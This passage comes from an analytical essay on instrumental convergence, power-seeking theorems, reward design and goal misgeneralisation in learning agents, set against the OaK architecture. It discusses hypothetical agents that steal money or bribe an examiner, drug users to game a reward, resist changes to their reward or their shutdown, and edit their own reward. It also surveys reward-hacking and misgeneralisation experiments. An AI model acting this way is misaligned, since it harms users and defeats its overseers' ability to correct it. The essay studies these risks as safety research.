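Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more impressive. This is plausible, since the appeal of general-purpose agents is that people can give them many different tasks. Still, walking into the next room is power-seeking only in a weak sense. The analysis shows how a tendency could appear as agents improve, but it doesn't measure how strong it would be outside a game, where designers choose rewards carefully rather than shuffling them.

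### Does an agent that picks its own targets count?

Whether an agent that sets its own goals is retargetable depends on which setting is changed. If it is the main reward, an OaK agent would be retargetable almost by definition, because its designers want one architecture that can learn to pursue any reward, reorganising its subtasks as it learns. The better it does this, the more closely it fits Turner and Tadepalli's condition, even though it invents its own subtasks.

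One could also treat the subtasks as settings. If a practice rule sometimes lets a subtask control the robot, moving a large bonus from the kitchen door to the washing machine will change where the robot goes. The theorem then implies that most ways of shuffling the bonuses would favour the larger set of outcomes. But the agent sets its bonuses according to what each feature has been worth, so the share of shuffles that favour an outcome is a poor guide to the goals it will set.

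The formula for a curiosity reward stays fixed, but the situations it rewards change as the agent learns. Turner and colleagues cite curiosity-driven Atari agents' avoidance of death as an example of instrumental convergence, although this behavior probably depended on restarts offering little novelty.

The connection is closest for an agent that expects to be given a new goal later and rewarded for achieving it. Before it knows the goal, its best policy is to move to the state with the highest average attainable value, which is nearly the definition of power. In the two-door example, such a robot would expect 0.75 per minute on the right and 0.5 in the cupboard, so it should always go right. An autotelic agent that planned across its future goals would be in this position. One that starts afresh after every goal would have no reason to save anything for the next. An OaK planner ignores future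 bonuses, so it would keep its options open only for the sake of the main reward.

### What pruning would keep

OaK discards options that planning never uses and ranks features partly by how much they help with planning. Options for getting access, energy or money help with many tasks, so they will appear in many plans, and the agent should tend to keep them while it discards many specialised ones. None of the works discussed so far makes this inference, and no experiment has tested it.

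Suppose the robot deletes any option that it hasn't used in a plan for 60 days. Each day, it has a 2 per cent chance of needing the watering can and a 30 per cent chance of needing the front-door key. The chance of going 60 days without needing the watering can is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. For the key, it is 0.7⁶⁰, or about one in two billion. After a few years, the robot may have lost and relearned how to fetch the watering can several times, but it will have practised getting the key throughout.

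Earlier work on options supports part of this. Turner and colleagues cite a 2002 method that finds bottlenecks and learns to navigate towards them, and they describe bottlenecks as useful for many goals. The hallway in the two-room experiment was a bottleneck, and a bank account could be similarly useful to an agent that buys things.

Having a skill for getting money is different from wanting money. The planner would still use the skill only when it predicted more main reward from doing so, and a robot that never needed to buy anything wouldn't acquire it. But the skill would make resource-seeking easier to consider, because the planner could compare "get money" with its other options in every state instead of having to find a long sequence of steps by chance.

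The rule for bonuses might weaken the tendency to seek resources, because a resource that is always equally valuable would make a poor subtask. But the rule might also strengthen it. Bonuses come from past weights, so stored electricity could keep a large bonus for months after a long power cut, and a practice rule might have the robot filling spare batteries while the mains worked.

### Why people would be means by default

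Skills for acquiring resources threaten people only if the main reward gives the planner a reason to use them against anyone. Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that any reward Silver and Sutton suggest would give it such a reason. He expects the kind of agents they describe to treat people, including their own programmers and users, with "callous indifference" unless somebody invents a reward that prevents it.

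Byrnes's argument starts with how an agent learns from watching others. Suppose it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that queues lead to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some. This gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people do adopt some of the wishes and norms of those around them, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An agent rewarded for step counts would have no such drives, so it could use even a very good understanding of people purely to pursue its reward, as a hunter uses knowledge of deer.

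Present language models don't fit this description, and Byrnes doesn't claim that they do. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) traces their abilities mainly to imitation. A model that learns to predict human writing picks up human habits, including kindness. Reinforcement learning and planning instead search for whatever actions achieve an objective, "by any means available". Under these methods, an objective such as "it's bad to lie" tends to become "it's bad to get caught lying".

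His best evidence is the long record of agents that exploited mistakes in their rewards, such as a boat in a racing game that went in circles collecting points while on fire. These cases show that agents pursue a score without regard for what the designer meant. They are weaker evidence that agents would seek resources, because the boat could not act outside the race.

To show why an agent might seek resources, Byrnes uses Silver and Sutton's example of a user who wants to learn Spanish. If the reward is the user's exam result in five years, the agent could do better by copying itself to earn or steal money around the world. The money could pay for tutors, research into teaching Spanish, or a bribe to the examiner. This example applies the convergence argument to an ordinary request. It shows that theft could increase the reward, but whether a trained agent would find such a plan depends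 on its abilities and on how closely it behaves like an ideal maximiser.

### Why adjusting the reward may not help

Silver and Sutton propose letting users' feedback adjust the reward. Byrnes replies that this only helps if some of the available rewards are safe. He imagines a system with 100 adjustable numbers, each setting the weight of one signal, such as profit or body mass index. He argues that if every combination would lead a capable agent to do something terrible, even a clever way of choosing among them would not help.

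The fitness assistant, whose reward was daily steps in thousands plus a weight times hours of sleep, can illustrate this. Byrnes suggests that such an assistant might attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker and drug the user to sleep. With invented numbers:

| What the assistant does | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward with a sleep weight of 1 | Reward with a sleep weight of 4 |
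|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a daytime walk | 10 | 8 | 18 | 42 |
| Uses the paint shaker and the drug | 100 | 14 | 114 | 156 |

Cheating scores higher on both signals, so honest advice can't get the higher combined score under any positive weights. The system could add the user's satisfaction as a third signal, or make human feedback the agent's only overall objective. Silver and Sutton mention the second option as another way of viewing their proposal. Byrnes answers that the agent could then force or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

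An agent judges a plan by its learned value function before it acts, and the reward corrects that function only afterwards. This is soon enough for most mistakes, but too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward. The agent may also oppose the correction in advance. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become someone who craves it. An assistant that values step counts could have a similar reason to stop its user from changing the reward.

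Designers normally deal with bad behaviour by switching the agent off, changing something and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for quite a while and then fail, once agents can plan around the people who would switch them off. His forecast is hard to test, because a long run of well-behaved agents would fit his view as well as Sutton's, and he expects developers to train away any early warning signs. His claim that no known reward would make such an agent care about people is easier to check, since anyone could refute it by proposing a reward that would. He has no solution, but he thinks one probably exists.

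### Curiosity without kindness

Byrnes doesn't think that intrinsic motivation would fix the problem. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he sorts the drives that designers could build into a brain-like AI by how much the AI needs them. An innate drive for curiosity is plausibly essential for general intelligence. A drive to be kind to one's friends is part of human nature but isn't essential, and designers could also add drives that no animal has, such as one for predicting share prices.

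Developers have a strong incentive to include curiosity, because an agent without it might never learn enough to be useful. They have less incentive to include kindness, and according to Byrnes they wouldn't know how. He therefore considers an AI with dangerous, non-human motives the default outcome. Curiosity would lead such an agent to study people, but it could do so with no more concern for them than for a washing machine.

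In a reply to readers of *We need a field of reward function design* (2025), Byrnes counts a curiosity drive among the ideas that a science of designing rewards should cover. He thinks an agent needs the drive early in training and that designers could probably turn it off later. By then, the agent would know enough to investigate things when it had a use for the answer. Turning the drive off would remove one final goal, but the agent would keep what it had learned, and the rest of its reward would determine how it used that knowledge. In one of Byrnes's examples, the remaining reward is for increases in the developer's bank balance.

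## The case that these arguments predict little

Critics of the convergence argument mostly accept that money, energy and staying switched on would help with many goals, but they doubt that this helps much in predicting what a particular agent will do. They object to different steps of the argument, and some of their objections are much stronger when the argument is applied to a trained network than to an agent that plans for reward.

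### From useful to pursued

Because certain things would be useful to agents, Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow offers himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

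Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims of increasing strength:

1. Certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

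Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI might take over the world depends on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of convergence don't establish it.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that when an agent has several goals, staying switched on may help with one of them but not with the goals taken together. For example, running all night might help a robot keep the rooms tidy but interfere with its goal of letting the family sleep.

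Some defenders reply that a superintelligent agent would need much less effort to get resources, so it would be more willing to get them. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires, and Bostrom himself holds that we can't infer an agent's desires from its intelligence. Gallow's answer seems right for moral scruples, but the chance of failure is also a drawback, and it usually falls as ability rises, whatever the agent wants.

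Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the objection. They suggest that an AI could want power without wanting it enough to seek human extinction, just as a state can seek power without destroying all its competitors.

### How wrong the goal would have to be

Defenders often support the third claim by arguing that people will build agents with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough, since a system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. He describes two kinds of error that would be serious enough, and the robot that locks children in the hall can illustrate both on a small scale.

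Locking the children in raises the robot's reward from 120 to 240 an hour. If its designers subtract 100 an hour for doing so, the robot still gains 20. Thorstad calls this kind of error catastrophic underweighting when the harm given too little weight is human disempowerment. A penalty of 1,000 would protect the children in the flat, but it wouldn't protect guests in a hotel if locking them up kept another 20 rooms tidy and added 1,200 an hour to the robot's reward. He calls this rapid swamping, because the agent can achieve so much of its goal that the total outweighs the harm.

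Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would make such errors, because language models already understand morality quite well. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

A refusal in a conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do over months of independent work. An agent can also know something is wrong and do it anyway. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, but he thinks anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to argue that the motivation will be missing.

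### What counting shows

The power-seeking theorems are about how many arrangements of the same rewards across different outcomes favour each choice. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has. If the cupboard is worth 0.9 to a robot and no other room is worth more than 0.6, the robot will go into the cupboard, even though 18 of the 24 possible arrangements would have sent it the other way.

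He gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the moral values of these four acts were shuffled at random, helping would usually no longer be the best, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her.

Defenders can reply that designers might easily end up with one of the other arrangements by mistake. Thorstad answers that this assumes designers have little control over what they build, which is part of what the argument has to show. He also quotes a more specific reply from Turner and Tadepalli, who speculated that different rewards would train different internal goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Their theorem would then also cover the trained goals. Thorstad points out that they haven't proved this link and that, even if it holds, designers don't choose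 rewards by shuffling them.

The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose the cupboard opens into 97 of these states, while the hall still leads to three rooms. By the earlier reasoning, a patient robot would choose the cupboard under 97 per cent of arrangements. If agents can only count sheep in Dreamland, most would end up doing something harmless.

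If defenders accept this conclusion, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make agents safe. They could reasonably reply that a sophisticated agent would see 97 nearly identical cells as one option, but then they can no longer infer much from shutdown being a single state and would have to look at what the agent values.

### Goals picked at random

Many critics reject the defenders' assumption that nobody can predict a superintelligent agent's desires, so we should treat them as a random draw. Gallow grants this assumption and asks what a rational agent with random desires would do.

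In his model, the value an agent places on each possible outcome is random. The values are independent of each other, and each is distributed symmetrically around the same average. In any single decision, the agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one of them is seizing a power station.

With three or more acts, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If the values also follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected value is

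σ√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*_k²)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. For example, suppose an agent can choose among three acts that have no outcomes in common:

| Act | Standard deviation | Chance of being the best act |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | σ | 38% |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.71σ | 33% |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.50σ | 29% |

The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over good and bad ones, so the act is seldom the best or the worst choice. Gallow's example has the same three percentages. He also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent when there are three acts.

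This bias doesn't clearly favour survival or self-improvement. An agent may be unable to predict what it will do once it is cleverer, and a very disruptive agent may leave more to chance by surviving than by dying.

Gallow finds that an agent making decisions in several stages has two more biases, one against having its desires changed and another towards acts that allow more choices later. He uses "bias" to mean only that the agent is more likely to make a choice than if it picked at random. He finds no such bias towards survival, technology, self-improvement or resources. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by pursuing any of them.

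The result for single decisions is little evidence for or against convergence, because the point of getting money is to be better placed for a later decision. The assumption that values are independent is also unrealistic. A robot that likes a kitchen with three clean plates will probably like one with four, so averaging over similar outcomes would reduce the spread much less than the formula implies. Gallow's result about later choices avoids the first problem and is the one that gives the convergence thesis some support.

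*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow without relying on random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, switching the agent off too early makes success less likely, whatever most other goals would favour. This is a simpler reason to expect that an agent would rather stay on, provided it counts the shutdown as a loss. The argument doesn't extend to seeking money or land.

### When power gives no ranking

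In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He thinks small biases are still a concern, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one situation allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first also extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, almost any agent will choose it and accept at least a small risk for it.

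Real choices are rarely so simple, because each option usually rules out something that the other allows. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do. His proof uses an example with four rooms.

Suppose a robot will end up at random in the kitchen, the bedroom, the study or the cupboard. It can press one of two buttons beforehand. The "exclude" button lets it rule out one room, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for each of the others. The "favour" button lets it raise the probability of one room to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. These are the expected values for two kinds of robot:

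| What the robot wants | Exclude | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooms are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One room is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

If one button lets a robot avoid the one bad room and another lets it reach the one good room, a robot that is easy to please would press the first and a robot that is hard to please would press the second. Without knowing which kind of robot is more common, nobody can say which button a robot will probably press, and calling one button "more powerful" doesn't help.

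Absolute power is an exception. A robot that could go to any room would get 1 whatever its goal, so no goal would give it a reason to prefer either button. Absolute power is an idealisation, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for power still depends on its goals. Suppose the robot can gamble on getting the power to choose its room, and ends up with 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot that is hard to please can otherwise expect only 1/2, so it will gamble if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. The robot that is easy to please already gets 1 from the exclude button, so it has nothing to gain.

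Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be most informative about agents with a good chance of overwhelming everyone else. If future agents instead have many rivals of similar strength, seeking power will be risky and will prevent them from getting other things they may want, so the thesis may not be very informative about them.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, more power for one person usually means less for another.

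### Would an agent protect its goals?

Bostrom's list of convergent means includes keeping one's present goals, since an agent that stops wanting something will do less to bring it about. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Someone who plans to run a marathon but never trains is failing to take the means to their goal, but this is no longer true if they give up the plan, because they no longer have the goal.

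The paper's argument depends on the difference between choosing suitable means to an end and having good reasons for the end itself. The convergence thesis concerns only means, so it doesn't imply that abandoning a goal is a mistake.

A critic on the forum LessWrong replied to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that the debate was over words. The critic worries about agents that want something as deeply as Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Such an agent would object to a pill that made it want to kill, even if taking it broke no rule of rationality. The paper's argument therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent must protect its goals, but an agent could still protect them because of how it makes decisions.

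### Reward as a signal and reward as a target

Alexander Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, has also made one of the sharpest criticisms of them. On 16 May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post explaining the first results. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the type of simplified environment the theorems assume.) He still considered the post's narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does.

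He explained the problem in a 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The theorems describe agents that choose whatever earns the most reward. In the training methods he had in mind, reward instead determines how strongly each experience changes the network. In simplified form, the update is

θ ← θ + α*R* ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

Here θ is the network's weights, α is a step size, *R* is the reward, and ∇ log π(*a*|*s*) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action just taken more likely in that state. Real algorithms usually replace *R* with a measure of how much better the result was than expected.

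Suppose a robot with a single adjustable weight opens a door half the time, and its training uses a step size of 0.1. If it opens the door and receives a reward of 1, the probability of opening it again rises to about 51 per cent. A reward of 4 would raise it to 55 per cent. The update formula doesn't require the robot to represent reward or want it. If someone disconnected the reward after training, the robot would go on opening the door just as often.

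In his 2023 note, Turner said that his later work with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically. In the 2024 memo, he listed both papers as irrelevant counting arguments and regretted spending thousands of hours on such theorems. He also quoted Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on why counting can mislead. Of the functions that fit a set of practice sums, far more get new sums wrong than get them all right, but networks trained on four-digit addition still learn to add. The number of possible results is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

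Turner acknowledges as a fairly good counterargument that human brains learn from reward and people often care about something closely related to it. One could also reply that the convergence argument never depended on reward being the goal, since money and computers could help with any other ambitious goal that training produced. Turner's objection shows that we can't tell from the reward function what the agent's goal will be, or whether it will have one.

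The memo also covers only language models that companies train to predict text and then adjust lightly using people's ratings. It explicitly excludes systems trained to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training a model for a very long time on tasks that reward results, someone, apparently Turner, replied that this could be a very bad idea because "you train for agency, you might well get agency".

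### When the agent plans for reward

An OaK agent plans for predicted reward, so the robot could order a spare battery even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. Turner's objection is much weaker against such an agent, because reward is its target by design.

It doesn't disappear, because the planner works with learned estimates. If tidy rooms have always looked a certain way on camera, the model may predict reward from the camera image, and the planner may then aim for that image rather than a tidy room. The policy that controls the motors could also retain habits that planning hasn't yet corrected.

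Thorstad's point about moral understanding is stronger for language models than for an OaK agent. Byrnes's argument implies that any scruples an OaK agent had would have to come from its reward.

The objections to random goals apply fully to an OaK agent, because designers choose its reward. Its behavior can't be predicted from Turner's theorems or Gallow's biases, but anyone who knows the reward and the surroundings can work out some of it directly. The prediction then depends on details that the general arguments leave out, such as whether time passes for the robot while it is off. If it does, the robot loses 960 in reward over eight hours without power, at 2 a minute. If its clock stops too, a night switched off lowers its reward only through any mess it finds in the morning. How the robot will treat permanent shutdown is harder to predict, because it can never learn from experience what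 follows.

Whether the robot would protect its goal also depends on how its planner evaluates the future. Suppose it receives an average reward of 2 a minute for tidy rooms, and the family wants to reward it for watering plants instead, which would bring 3. The robot has a reason to resist if its planner counts future tidy rooms, but a reason to welcome the change if its planner predicts the reward it will actually receive. The Alberta design learns from the rewards that arrive, which suggests that its agents would accept such a change. They would also have a reason to raise the reward number themselves if they could.

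Thorstad's question about degree remains open even for a perfect planner. An agent that maximises average reward will eventually make up for any one-off loss of reward that brings a lasting gain, but protecting what it acquires can keep reducing its reward. If extra equipment would raise the robot's average from 3.98 to 3.99, but guarding it from the family would take away 0.02 a minute, the robot would do better without the equipment. An agent close to absolute power would lose little reward this way, because nobody could take anything back.

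## Whether a means can become an end in a learning agent

A robot that charges its battery so it can tidy has no drive for electricity. It would have one if it kept gathering charge after it stopped expecting more reward from doing so. The views first disagree about whether learning agents make that change. If the reward keeps subtasks subordinate, the agent will drop any means that stops bringing reward. The convergence argument doesn't depend on the change, but an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would be harder to satisfy, because reaching its other goals wouldn't stop it from seeking more. Anyone who doubts that the reward reveals an agent's goal has to allow that training might produce an agent that wants resources in this way.

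A means could become an end in three ways. A designer or evolution could build the means into the reward. Training could leave the agent with a habit of pursuing the means. Or an intrinsic reward that a designer added to help with the task could outweigh the reward for the task itself.

### Rewarding something other than success

Designers sometimes get more of what they want by rewarding something else. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by separating two numbers that usually coincide. One is the reward the agent learns from. The other, which they call fitness, is the measure of success. They looked for the reward function *r* that makes

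E[*F*(*h*)]

as large as possible, where *h* is the whole life of an agent that learns from *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, and E is the average over a range of environments. One candidate is to reward fitness directly, so the best reward function can't do worse than that. The experiments tested whether it does better.

In one of them, a simulated bird lives in nine squares that form three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. It learns a model of its world and makes a new plan at every step.

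The candidate rewards had two parts, one for eating and one for doing something the bird hadn't done lately in the same situation. Repeating an action *c* steps after the bird last took it in that situation earned 1 − 1/*c*, which is 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
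| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating ate about one worm in its life. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck. Moving at random worked about 56 times better. Under the best reward, a meal added 0.147, while taking an action neglected for ten steps added 0.89, about six times as much.

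This bird scored its plans by exactly what counted as success, but it failed because its model was wrong. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations. They quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a person who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by wanting only descendants, but that a person without that understanding does better by also wanting food and sex.

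In their other experiment, an agent had to open a box and eat the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalized the agent by 0.05 for each ordinary hungry step, but by only 0.01 for a step on which a box was opening. The agent therefore opened the empty boxes and learned how to reach them, so it was ready when the food arrived.

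Neither experiment could have produced a drive for resources, because the researchers chose what the rewards could depend on and didn't include anything the agent could store. The experiments do give designers of limited agents a reason to turn a useful means into an end.

A gentler method, called a shaping reward, speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. It has the same effect as starting the agent with different value estimates, which experience then overwrites. A means that a designer encourages in this way stays a means. But in the box world, the encouragement could fade before the food appeared. In the worm world it wouldn't help at all, because getting stuck was the best policy according to the bird's faulty model, and a shaping reward would leave that unchanged.

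### What human curiosity is evidence of

Curiosity is the most familiar example of a means that became an end. Knowledge helps people find food and avoid danger, but people also want to know things that will never help them. According to one old theory, each person learns to be curious because exploring leads to food and so becomes attractive in itself.

Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to reject that theory. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings rewards. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles with no other reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. The attraction of exploring also lasts when no food follows, whereas a learned attraction fades unless the animal keeps getting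 the reward it predicts.

So evolution turned curiosity from a means into an end over many generations, and each child starts with the result rather than making that change by learning during its life. The example supports the worry about what designers will put into a reward, but it is mildly reassuring about what an agent might come to want through its own learning, since learned attractions faded once they no longer led to reward.

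Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the comparison differently in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare training to evolution, and the trained network to a person who cares about food and love more than about having as many descendants as possible. That fits a network whose weights stay fixed after training. An OaK agent keeps learning throughout its life, so it is more like the animal whose learned attractions can fade.

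A designer could still give an OaK agent a drive, because OaK's planner and pruning both measure usefulness by the main reward. If that reward includes curiosity, the planner will favor options that satisfy curiosity, and the agent will keep them. Sutton wants the reward to include a component for growing understanding.

A more capable agent might need less help of this kind. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could plan its way to the next worm. To test this, one could repeat the search for the best reward using birds with progressively better memories, and add a reward for stored food to the candidates. If the best weight on neglected actions fell towards zero as memory improved, installed drives would only be compensating for the weaknesses of less capable agents. Designers would have a practical reason to build in a drive for resources if the best reward included a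 bonus for storing more food than the bird could eat.

### Keys that open nothing

Training can produce an agent that pursues a means even when the reward is exactly what the designer wants. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

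The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it learned from. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn than opening chests because it happened more often and went together with reward during training. They report that the agent earned much less reward in the test mazes than in training, but not how many spare keys it collected, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly the agent preferred keys to chests.

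The agent could find its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, so it wasn't replaying a memorised route. To distinguish goals from habits more carefully, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is heading for some goal, or it is following a fixed rule that turns what it sees into a movement. In an empty grid, their method gave a path that led efficiently to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave aimless wandering a probability of 0.07. But they generated those paths themselves to imitate different kinds of failure, and they didn't apply the method to the agent that collected keys.

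Keys are a simple resource, since the agent can store them for later use, so this is fairly direct evidence that training can leave an agent gathering more of a resource than it needs. But the agent didn't learn during the test, so it had no chance to discover that spare keys were worthless.

### How much contrary experience it takes

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game to measure how many key-rich mazes an agent must see in training to avoid misgeneralising. The common mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the rare, key-rich ones had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least 7 keys were useless. With ordinary training, the agents misgeneralised until about 10 per cent of the training mazes were key-rich.

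A few such mazes may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that pursues keys for their own sake scores 1 in common mazes and 0 in key-rich ones. If one maze in a hundred is key-rich, pursuing keys this way lowers the agent's average score by 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the behavior in place, and the same agent would score 0 in a world where every maze is key-rich. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training can end with such an agent, and the experiments suggest that it often does.

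The amount of contrary experience needed varies a great deal and is hard to predict. In a maze where a mouse had to learn to seek cheese instead of the dish that usually held it, 1 per cent contrary experience was enough. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement in CoinRun, a game about reaching a coin, when the coin's position was random in 2 per cent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each CoinRun training level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was always somewhere near the top right corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

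Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training agents on the mazes where they scored furthest below the best possible score. When a program calculated that best score exactly, their most flexible method of choosing mazes prevented the problem even when key-rich mazes were extremely rare. When the method had to estimate the best score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Because there were so few chests, the agent seldom scored well by luck, so its past scores gave little sign of how much better it could do. An OaK agent would have a similar difficulty, because it learns only from its own experience.

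### Which mistakes planning would correct

Whether OaK's planner would break a habit depends on which part of the agent learned it. Langosco and colleagues found two mistakes in a single CoinRun agent. During training, the coin had always been beside the wall at the right-hand end of the level, so the value function learned to rate that end highly, with or without a coin, while the policy learned to keep moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot that its value function rated highest.

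A planner that used this value function would have corrected the policy's mistake by stopping at the wall, but it would still have ignored the coin. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that if a planner's learned estimate of reward is biased, improving its model of the world can make the outcome worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

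Suppose an OaK agent has lived among plentiful chests and has learned that each key in its bag is worth 0.9 of a chest. It then moves to a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests. The planner still values a fourth key at 0.9 and sends the agent to fetch it. Pruning doesn't remove the option for fetching keys, because the planner keeps choosing it. But the agent is still learning. If each useless key lowers the estimate by a tenth, the estimate falls to 48 per cent of its original value after seven such keys and to less than 1 per cent after 44. From then on, the planner should leave spare keys alone, and the agent would eventually discard the option if it had no other use. On this account, the agent pursues spare keys because of a mistaken prediction, which experience gradually corrects, and collecting keys never becomes a final goal.

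The correction could be slower than that. No single weight fits this maze, because three of the keys are worth a chest each and the other seven are worth nothing. The agent needs a feature such as "keys that still have a chest to open", and generating new features is one of the unsolved parts of OaK. Mistakes that lose little value also produce weak corrections. With the discount of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a 50-step detour for a spare key reduces the value of the remaining chests by only 5 per cent. A practice rule could also keep the agent gathering keys after the planner had stopped selecting that behaviour.

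Researchers could test this by running an OaK-like agent in one continuous maze where chests are plentiful at first and keys are plentiful later. They would record how many spare keys the agent collects and how much it predicts another key is worth at the time. If both numbers fall together, the keys were only ever a means. If the agent keeps collecting keys after their predicted value has reached zero, and even accepts a penalty to do so, collecting has become an end. Repeating the experiment with planning or pruning switched off would show how much each contributes. A small version would need only a continual learner with a few options and a planner, not the full architecture.

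### When an extra reward outweighs the task

An agent can also neglect its task without any habit or mistaken prediction, simply because an intrinsic reward pays better. A blog post, *Goal Hijacking*, describes the arithmetic. Suppose an agent receives 1 for finishing its task, which ends the episode, and 0.1 for novelty on every step until then. With a discount of 0.99, carrying on forever is worth

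0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.99² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10

so the agent does best by never finishing.

The post stresses that discounting shrinks a distant final reward, but distance often makes no difference. Let the final reward be *R* and the novelty reward *b* per step, and suppose the agent finds as much novelty on the way to the goal as anywhere else. If it finishes after *T* steps instead of carrying on, its total changes by

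γ^*T* (*R* − *b*/(1 − γ))

and whether this is positive doesn't depend on *T*. In the example, *R* has to exceed 10 whether the goal is five steps away or five thousand. Distance counts against the goal only if the way there is duller than the alternative.

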